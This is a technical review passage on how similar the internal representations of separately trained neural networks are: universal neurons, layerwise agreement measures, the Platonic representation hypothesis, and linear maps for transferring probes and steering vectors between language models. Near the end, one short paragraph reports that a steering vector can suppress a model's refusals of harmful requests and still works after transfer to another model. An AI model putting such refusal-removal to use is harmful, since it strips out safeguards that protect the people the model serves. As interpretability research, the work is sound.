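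For the largest Pythia models in the table, a barrier of 4.60 means that the worst mixture gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models do, on a geometric average. With a barrier of 0.23, it gives about four fifths. The barrier was also low for a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but much higher for OLMo-7B, another openly released language model, so size alone doesn't determine whether two models can be averaged.

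Weight matching alone hardly helped, and for three of the seven pairs it raised the barrier slightly or moderately. It already included a rotation of the residual stream, so a lack of rotations can't be the reason. Most of the improvement came from choosing the transformations by their effect on the loss. Li and Shen kept the pairing of neurons and heads fixed during this training and found that letting it change made no difference. The maps inside attention heads did matter, since leaving out those for the values and outputs raised the barrier for Pythia 160M from 0.18 to 0.37.

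Choosing transformations by their effect on the loss resembles task-loss matching in stitching. A stitching layer can turn one class cluster into another, but these transformations can't, because each leaves its own network's function unchanged. The training may still find an arrangement in which two different networks merely interfere with each other as little as possible. The low barriers show that the models are compatible after a change of axes, but are not good evidence that the models' neurons correspond.

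### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons across five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and, for each feed-forward neuron in one copy, found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four. They subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

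Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M and was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These figures depend on a strict threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled basis. A neuron with a correlation of 0.7 would fail if its baseline were 0.3. The shares therefore can't be compared with Li and colleagues' count of AlexNet channels with a partner correlated above 0.5, which had no baseline subtracted. They also don't show that the remaining 95 to 99% of neurons carry different information in each model, since rotated copies of the same subspace would also fail this test.

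The neurons that recur tend to be inactive most of the time and respond strongly to something specific. A neuron that matched well in one of the other models usually matched well in all of them, and its counterparts tended to be at a similar depth. Many universal neurons in the first two layers respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Neurons that respond to a token's position in the text are concentrated in the first three layers, and those that respond to the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero. Neurons for grammatical features such as plurals and negation occur throughout the network.

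Neurons in later layers are easier to classify by their effect on the output. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, become more common. In the last few layers, they are outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of such a set. This pattern was nearly the same in all five copies, and similar in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Separately trained language models can therefore have the same kinds of neurons at similar depths even when few of their individual neurons match.

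## 2024-2026: at which depth language models agree

Studies that compare whole layers of language models mostly test whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, rather than comparing single neurons. Since 2024, several groups have measured this agreement layer by layer. Some found it highest in the middle layers and others found it about equal at every depth, partly because they used different measures, texts and pairs of models.

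### Nearest neighbours, ranks and dimensions

To calculate mutual k-NN, researchers run the same n texts through two models and pick one layer from each. For every text i, they list the k other texts with the closest activations in each layer, N_A(i) and N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

mutual k-NN = (1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Suppose layer A places four texts at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and layer B places them at 0, 1, 10 and 7. With k = 1, three of the texts have the same nearest neighbour in both layers. The third text is closest to the second in A but to the fourth in B, so the score is 0.75. Two unrelated layers score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.33 here and 0.005 for ten neighbours among 2,048 texts.

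Mutual k-NN gives no credit for a near miss. With k = 10, a neighbour in A that is only the 11th closest text in B counts the same as one that is the 2,000th. Information imbalance uses these ranks. It takes each text's single nearest neighbour in A, finds that neighbour's rank by distance in B, and adds up the ranks:

Δ(A → B) = (2/n²) Σ rank_B(i, nearest neighbour of i in A)

A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that closeness in A does not help predict closeness in B. With 10,000 texts, for example, an average rank of 500 gives Δ = 0.1. The value can differ between the two directions. If distances in A depend on topic and length but distances in B depend only on topic, neighbours in A will also be close in B, so Δ(A → B) is low. Neighbours in B may have very different lengths, so Δ(B → A) is higher.

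The two measures can rank pairs of layers differently. With 10,000 texts, for example, one pair of layers might have the same nearest neighbour for half of the texts, while for the other half, the nearest neighbour in one layer ranks 1,999th in the other. Mutual 1-NN is then 0.5 and information imbalance (Δ) is 0.2. If every nearest neighbour in a second pair ranks 500th, mutual 1-NN is 0 and Δ is 0.1. The first pair is more alike by mutual 1-NN but less alike by Δ, which is lower for more similar layers.

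Intrinsic dimension describes a single layer. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to give a position on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. The usual estimators use how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows roughly as r^d, so the 2k-th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Researchers measure the ratio around many points and choose the d that fits best.

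### A high-dimensional phase in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of five language models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer. The inputs were sets of 10,000 extracts, each 20 tokens long, from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. Cheng and colleagues used the activations for the last token, the only one whose vector can contain information about the whole extract.

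The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096, and it rose and fell similarly across the layers of all five models. The main peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to 23. A second peak followed near the last layers and was smaller than the first, except in OLMo, where it was as high.

Untrained models had no peak. Across saved copies of Pythia from successive stages of training, the peak grew. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak therefore depends on learned processing of meaningful text, not on the architecture alone. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the peak again with a different estimator and longer extracts in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters,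 three of them not tested in the earlier work.

Cheng and colleagues then measured information imbalance between layers of different models. Low values were concentrated where both layers were within their model's peak, meaning the models had similar neighbourhoods there. OPT's late peak also matched the earlier peaks of the other models, so the best-matching layers were not always at the same depth. Pythia and OPT had the highest dimensions, and their peak layers predicted those of the other models better than the reverse.

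The paper also reports low imbalance outside the peaks, which summaries of this work tend to omit. It suggests that high dimension may be sufficient for agreement between models but not necessary. The charts show which pairs of layers had an imbalance below 0.1, but they don't give an average for each depth. The threshold is also fairly loose. With 10,000 texts, it allows a text's nearest neighbour in one model to have an average rank of 500 in the other, which is the edge of the closest 5%.

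Cheng and colleagues also tried linear CKA, representational similarity analysis and a neighbour-overlap score much like mutual k-NN. Only linear CKA gave interpretable results, which broadly agreed with those from information imbalance.

The peak in dimension coincides with a change in what the layers contain. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. As the dimension rose, the classifiers became worse at recovering the length of a sentence or the words in it. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb nearly reached its maximum within the peak. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error), but this result comes from only five models.

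*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that vision models with a lower local dimension were more alike, as measured by how well a linear map predicted one model's activations from another's. Yu and colleagues compared whole models, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared layers within models, so both results can hold. But a high intrinsic dimension alone doesn't show that two networks agree, and whether it helps to cause agreement in language models is a separate question.

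### Agreement at matching relative depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made a much broader comparison of 24 models from five developers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the last token's activations and calculated mutual 10-NN for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

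In one example, based on an article about ice climbing, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B agrees far better with a layer of another company's model, Gemma-2-9B, than with a later layer of Llama. Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 share seven of the article's ten nearest neighbours, while chance would give an average of 0.05. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 share six. Llama's layers 10 and 30 share none.

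Several neighbours on the list shared by layers 10 and 20 have little to do with climbing but end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, as the article apparently does. Using the last token's activations probably gives extra weight to a text's ending. Wolfram and Schein accept that a superficial feature may explain this case, but point out that it wouldn't explain why the neighbours in two models depend on the same feature at one depth and on something else at another.

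Across the 24 models, layers match best at similar relative depths, such as halfway through both models, even if one has 80 layers and the other 32. The match is approximate, though. For example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, 31% of the way through, matches layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 48% of the way through. Early layers tend to correspond almost one to one, while long stretches of middle layers in a large model correspond to a few layers in a small one.

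For every pair of models, including pairs with Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer, average agreement was higher near the diagonal than away from it. Neighbouring layers are similar, which could make this difference look more reliable than it is. Wolfram and Schein therefore tested it by cutting each chart into blocks of 5 by 5 layers and shuffling the blocks. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005.

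Agreement along the diagonal was about as high in the middle layers as in the early and late ones. Wolfram and Schein plotted each layer's similarity score with the most similar layer of the other model, and the curves were roughly flat.

This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement is concentrated at the dimension peak, especially since both groups used last-token activations and some closely related models. But an information imbalance below 0.1 can reflect rough agreement about which texts are similar, while mutual 10-NN among 2,048 texts requires the same texts to be among the closest 0.5% in both representations. Rough agreement could peak in the middle layers while agreement on the closest neighbours stays flat. Cheng and colleagues found no clear pattern when they measured neighbour overlap, which fits this explanation, although neither group tested it directly.

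### The choice of texts changes the profile

Wolfram and Schein also repeated their comparison with strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks, and the depth of the strongest agreement changed. Early and late layers of different models still agreed about which strings were close, mostly because they grouped strings with the same last few characters. The middle layers disagreed. Random strings have little meaning to represent, and the middle layers apparently didn't use the same superficial features instead.

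Wolfram and Schein gave English book passages to one model and the German versions to another. Agreement was much weaker than when both received text in the same language, but it was highest in the middle layers.

Other studies found the same pattern within a single model. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), DeepSeek-V3's activations for a text and its translation predicted each other best in a central group of layers, for all six language pairs. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a similar profile for English and Polish in OLMo-3-7B. Both studies compare languages, so they don't show that two separately trained models are most alike in their middle layers when both read the same English text. A translation shares its meaning with the original but few of its words, so one would expect similarity to peak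 in the middle if the layers near the input and output depend more on the particular words.

Fine-tuning also changes how agreement varies with depth. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The two agreed strongly at every depth on web text, but they agreed much less in the later layers on prompts designed to test instruction-following.

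One fairly direct result favours the middle layers, but it comes from two models of the same family. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. After matching features between the models, SVCCA similarity peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, both near the middle. Scores were about 0.35 in the early layers and 0.37 at the larger model's last layer. However, the correlations between individual matched features were also high for some early and late pairs of layers, including layer 2 of both models, so the depth at which the models agreed depended on the score used.

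### The pair of models matters as well

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared language models with each other and with vision models. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through the vision models and the images' captions through the language models, then calculated mutual 10-NN for every pair of layers. For language models, they averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token's, which makes the result less dependent on how a caption ends.

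| Pair | Highest scores | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models (Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2) | About 0.5 | Many pairs of early-to-middle layers |
| Two vision models | 0.538 | Later layers |
| A vision and a language model (DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B) | 0.143 | DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30 |

The final layers never gave the highest score in these comparisons, and sometimes scored far below it. This matters because researchers often use the final layer by default when comparing models.

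The figure of 0.5 in early-to-middle layers is not a general result about language models, because it comes from comparing two models trained for different tasks. Qwen3-8B predicts the next token, while NV-Embed-v2 is an embedding model, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together so that a search engine can find them. Their later layers have to prepare different outputs, so it isn't surprising that they diverge. When Herbst and colleagues compared two models that both generate text, agreement often peaked in the later layers instead.

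The training objective seems to affect vision models in a similar way. According to *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, vision encoders represent the meaning of an image most predictably in their final layers, while autoregressive image models, which predict an image piece by piece, do so in their middle layers. In both cases, the same layers also best predict a language model's activations for the caption.

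### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Interest in comparing vision and language models comes largely from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. On this view, images and text are different projections of the same world, and a model that has to solve more tasks with more data has fewer good ways of representing that world. They compared 78 vision models using mutual k-NN and found that those that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar representations. They also found that language models that predict text better agree more with vision models about which Wikipedia image-caption pairs are close to one another. They acknowledge that images and text may contain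 different information, which would limit how far the two kinds of model can converge.

### How width and depth inflate the scores

Huh and colleagues scored each pair of models by the highest similarity between any layer of one and any layer of the other. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that greater width and depth can each raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations.

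Width inflates linear CKA even between layers of pure noise. If two unrelated layers each have d independent units of equal variance, their dot products still don't cancel exactly on a finite sample of n inputs, so linear CKA is about d/(n + d) on average. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 for 512 units and 0.8 for 4,096. The inflation is smaller in real networks, where fewer directions hold most of the variance, but it still grows with width. Mutual k-NN has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

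Depth inflates the highest score because deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high value. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but the deeper models still have an advantage.

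Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model so that, for example, each caption is paired with a random image. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recalculate every score and again take the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times (200 in their tests on synthetic data) and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the results exceed.
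5. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1. The shuffled scores have to go through the same search for the best pair of layers, because Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest value still favoured deeper models.

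Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the apparent upward trend had largely disappeared. For mutual k-NN, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to close neighbours showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

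The correction could also change the shape of a depth profile measured with CKA. All layers of a transformer's residual stream have the same width, but the number of directions that hold most of the variance can change from layer to layer, and the chance level changes with it. Raw CKA could therefore rise at some depth without any increase in real agreement. The effect was probably small in Cheng and colleagues' CKA check, because they had 10,000 texts per set. Mutual k-NN has the same chance level at every layer, so this problem doesn't affect the flat profile that Wolfram and Schein found.

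### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the surviving agreement is really local in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, and with so few items, two models may pick the same neighbours only because the collection contains nothing more similar. For example, a vision model given a photograph of a car and a language model given its caption may pick the same nearest neighbour if the collection contains only one other car. With thousands of cars, the vision model may pick one in the same pose while the language model picks one of the same make.

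To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million images and captions. Between a vision model and a language model, mutual 10-NN fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and mutual 1-NN fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead compared the closest 1% of each collection, which is about 150,000 neighbours per item in the largest one, the score stayed stable. These vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but hardly at all on the closest matches within them.

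In the same large collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models did much better, keeping scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Their agreement therefore can't be due only to a lack of alternatives. But the two language models that Koepke and colleagues name are different sizes of OpenLlama, which are more closely related than models from different developers.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue to become more like vision models. On the Wikipedia captions, models that score higher on reasoning and knowledge tests than those in the original study no longer followed the earlier trend. Herbst and colleagues suspect this is because the captions are often short and uninformative. They found a correlation of 0.46 between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 on the Wikipedia data, but 0.66 with detailed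 descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement. Some of the apparent levelling-off may therefore come from poor captions, but agreement with vision models isn't a general measure of a language model's capability.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, looked for the same difference between coarse and fine agreement within language models. They compared 16 models at the second-to-last layer, using a version of representational similarity analysis that can give more weight to nearby pairs of texts. The correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts. It fell to 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one text was among the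 closest 20% to the other in at least one of the models, and to about 0.10 when they kept only the closest 0.5%.

This is consistent with the finding that neighbour agreement rises with capability while corrected global agreement doesn't, because neighbour agreement can rise and still be low. Wu and Khosla compare fine and coarse agreement within each pair of models, while Gröger and colleagues examine which kind increases as models improve.

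The value of 0.10 may also make the models look more different than they are. Distances vary less among the closest pairs, so small differences between the models affect the correlation more. Two models could have many of the same neighbours but in a different order. Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that their score can be higher for nearby pairs than for all pairs, so the fall isn't built into the formula, but the narrower range of distances still affects the score.

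The range of models probably matters too. Wu and Khosla included older GPT-2 models and encoders, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, alongside recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Koepke and colleagues, by contrast, compared six language models on long descriptions of photographs and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the models' distances, even for photographs of the same category. Language models can evidently agree on fine distinctions when the texts describe them in detail. Wu and Khosla found weaker agreement on sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in content: the correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for a varied set of sentences. At every depth, agreement was lowest for this kind of sentence group out of the five they tested.

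## 2025-2026: linear maps between the hidden states of language models

Two language models can place the same texts near each other even if no linear map translates one model's hidden states (its residual-stream activations) into the other's. For example, if layer A spaces 100 texts evenly along a straight line and layer B spaces them around most of a circle, each text has the same two nearest neighbours in both layers, but no linear map can bend the line into the circle. Since 2025, several groups have fitted linear maps between language models' hidden states to test whether they can be translated this way.

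### Fitting and testing a map

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the hidden states at one chosen layer of each.
2. Pair the states. If the models split text into tokens in the same way, each token in one has an exact counterpart in the other. If they don't, researchers pair tokens that end at the same character, or use only the last token of each text.
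3. Fit an affine map h_B ≈ h_A P + b by least squares.
4. Test the map on new text, either by its R² or by its effect inside the receiver.

This is direct matching, so the objections to task-trained stitching layers mostly don't apply.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They trained the maps in both directions together on 180,000 extracts of web text, with an extra penalty if one map failed to undo the other. They then stitched the models together with the maps and tested the stitched models on 1,000 new extracts. The loss in the table is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

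| Sender, layer | Receiver, layer | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Stitched loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 | Pythia-160M, 4 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | Pythia-70M, 3 | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | GPT-2 medium, 10 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium, 10 | GPT-2 small, 6 | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | Gemma-2-9B, 33 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 33 | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

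The stitched networks work, but not as well as the originals. With GPT-2 small as the sender and GPT-2 medium as the receiver, the stitching penalty of 0.31 means that the stitched network gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 73% of the probability the intact receiver gives it. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the figure is 40%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits performance. That fits the GPT-2 result, where the stitched loss almost equals the smaller model's own. But the other five stitched networks do clearly worse than both models they combine, so the maps must also reduce performance.

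Chen and colleagues picked a layer of the smaller model and used SVCCA to find the most similar layer of the larger one. This gave them SVCCA scores for all pairs of layers, but they fitted maps at only one pair for each family, so they did not compare maps at different depths.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a list of features f and then rebuilds h from them:

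f = σ(hW_e + b_e), ĥ = fW_d + b_d

Each column of W_e detects one feature, and σ sets weak detections to zero. The corresponding row of W_d is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt state.

Chen and colleagues use a small model's autoencoder in a larger model by mapping the larger model's hidden state into the small model's space, applying the autoencoder and mapping the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps combine into a new autoencoder for the larger model. Its encoder matrix is P↓W_e and its decoder matrix is W_dP↑, with adjusted offsets, where P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the maps into and out of the small model's space, and W_e and W_d are the original encoder and decoder matrices.

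The small models' autoencoders left between 11% and 21% of the variance in their own hidden states unexplained. After transfer, without further training, they left 39% unexplained in GPT-2 medium, 42% in Gemma-2-9B and 52% in Pythia-160M. Some loss is unavoidable, since the features transferred from Gemma-2-2B can span at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. Starting from the transferred features still reduced the computation needed to train an autoencoder that explained about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M by 30 to 50%, compared with training from scratch. This comparison counts the computation used to fit the map but not to train the small model's autoencoder.

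Some features transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content, and called a feature structural if it was active in every version and semantic otherwise. In GPT-2, the structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This may be because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, a larger model uses its additional dimensions mainly for more specific meanings.

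To explain why such maps might exist, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that models with the same tokenizer and training data draw on one universal set of features, and that each model's hidden states are a projection of those features into fewer dimensions. If so, an affine map can take one model's hidden states to the shared features and from there to the other model's hidden states.

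The paper's evidence comes from using least squares to predict the decoder matrix of an autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B from that of an autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The remaining error, the square root of the summed squared differences, was about 114, which the paper considers small. But each decoder has 16,384 rows, and if every row has length 1, as is the usual convention, the size of the whole matrix measured the same way is √16,384 = 128. An error of 114 therefore leaves 79% of the matrix's squared size unexplained, about the same as the 78% that would remain after predicting it from 3,584 columns of unrelated random numbers.

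So the decoder comparison gives no evidence of a linear relation. Bello and colleagues got much larger errors with random matrices, but random matrices scaled to match the decoders should give an error of about 113, so theirs probably had larger entries. The failure isn't evidence against the hypothesis either, because the calculation assumes that rows with the same number in the two decoders describe the same feature, and nothing makes separately trained autoencoders put their features in the same order.

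*Semantic Convergence* avoided this problem by first matching the features of the same two models. It did compare layers systematically, but it found a peak near the middle layers in a similarity score, not in the fit of a map between hidden states.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

A probe is a direction w used to detect a concept in a hidden state h. The score wᵀh should be high when the concept is present and low when absent. Researchers add a steering vector to the hidden state while the model runs to change the model's behaviour. They often calculate this vector as a mean difference, which is the average hidden state for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

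Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them, without retraining, to translated hidden states from Pythia-160M. Probes that used the whole hidden state were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did better than probes that used random features on most tasks, but did poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features nearly closed the gap, so the features still contained the information needed for the tasks.

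The steering experiment used vectors that make Gemma-2 answer in another language and tested them on 163 prompts that don't ask for one. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language. A native vector comes from the model being steered, and a transferred one from the other model.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, transferred | 9B, native | 9B, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
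| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Transfer worked almost perfectly for German and hardly at all for Hungarian. Languages more common in the web text tended to transfer better, probably because fitting a map on mostly English text does little to make it reproduce a direction that matters only for Hungarian. The failures may therefore reflect the fitting data more than a difference between the models. The native vectors are also an unreliable benchmark for the 9B model, since they failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, while the transferred vectors reached 53 to 69% for those languages.

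Bello and colleagues fitted their map on ten million tokens of text, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They chose layers at which steering worked in both models and did not compare maps between other layers. They recommend choosing layers at similar relative depths, but layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. They report a validation loss of 5.9, which can't be converted into a share of variance explained without knowing the scale of the activations.

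They tested the transferred vectors on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they measured how strongly the steered 9B model preferred one answer, once with its own vector and once with the transferred one. The average correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the trait. A high correlation doesn't by itself show that the transferred vectors work. It is calculated across questions, and some questions favour one answer whatever the steering, so two vectors with no effect would give a correlation of 1.

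The experiment on refusals is more convincing because it measured a change in behaviour. A vector calculated from harmless and harmful requests can stop a model from refusing harmful ones. A vector transferred from another model had about the same effect as the model's own over a range of strengths, though with only 15 responses at each strength.

### A map fitted without running any text

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used the models' vocabularies instead of their hidden states. A language model has an embedding vector for every token it can read and an unembedding vector for every token it can write. The model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's unembedding vector. Some models use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

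Lee and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and lower within Gemma 2. In the larger Llama models that have separate embedding and unembedding vectors, only the unembedding vectors correlated strongly with those of the other models.

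They then used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors, and applied it to steering vectors from hidden layers. On tests of traits such as sycophancy and refusal, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models usually changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did. Vectors for reducing toxic output also transferred between most of the GPT-2 models they tried.

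This can work because a vector added to the residual stream halfway through partly survives to the end, where it raises the scores of tokens with similar unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues found that the unembedding vectors closest to a steering vector often belong to words related to the behaviour. For example, vectors for preferring immediate rewards were close to those for "simple" and "straightforward", and reversing their sign brought them close to the one for "wait". But a steering vector can succeed by promoting a few words even if the rest of the hidden state doesn't align. Lee and colleagues also chose the layers for steering and used the same map for all of them, so their results don't show how alignment changes with depth.

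### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the transfer of probes and steering vectors between models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Suppose the map from A to B is h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, with the hidden states now written as columns. Adding a steering vector δ in A moves the translated state by

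M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ,

so δ becomes Mδ in model B. The offset b cancels. (Bello and colleagues' formula adds it to the transferred vector, which by this argument it shouldn't.)

A probe has to give the same score, which requires the map in the other direction. If h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, then

wᵀh_A ≈ (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc,

so w becomes Nᵀw. The last term adds the same constant to every score and doesn't affect which texts score highest.

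For example, suppose B's hidden states are the same as A's except that the first coordinate is ten times larger, so h_B = (10a₁, a₂). Steering A by (1, 1) is then equivalent to steering B by (10, 1). But a probe that computes a₁ + a₂, with weights (1, 1) in A, needs weights (0.1, 1) in B. The steering rule would give it weights (10, 1) and a score of 100a₁ + a₂, which depends almost entirely on the first coordinate. If B were a rotated copy of A, the two rules would give the same result.

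The encoder and decoder in Chen and colleagues' transferred autoencoder follow these two rules, since the encoder reads features and the decoder writes them. Lee and colleagues fitted their map to unembedding vectors, which act as probes for the next token, so the map follows the probe rule. But they used it on steering vectors, and it usually worked. Either the models within a family are related by something close to a rotation, or steering works even when the direction is fairly inaccurate.

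Reading and steering can favour different directions even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for how much the hidden states vary within each class, and a very large λ gives the mean difference itself. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had λ close to the average variance within the classes, while steering worked best nearer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 where chance is 0.5, yet it still steered the model.

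Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between the models on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, using only the last token of each. The maps had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia text, but 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes still kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean differences had 44 to 93% of the effect of the native ones, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

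The gap between probes and steering is less certain than these figures suggest. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a good probe can get noticeably worse while its AUROC falls only slightly. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and were ahead of steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. All 12 comparisons come from three models, and nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Steering may also have lost some of its effect because the maps fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well.

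The choice of rule made a large difference. Steering vectors did better under the steering rule in all 12 comparisons, but probes transferred into Gemma under that rule fell to near chance. A rotation alone transferred probes about as well as the affine maps in 10 of the 12 comparisons. So models from different developers seem to have fairly similar geometry for reading these two concepts, as well as the same linearly readable information.

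Successful steering is weaker evidence of shared geometry. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred the sentiment vectors of Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the transferred vectors had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own sentiment vector, even though they were no closer to it than vectors calculated from shuffled labels.

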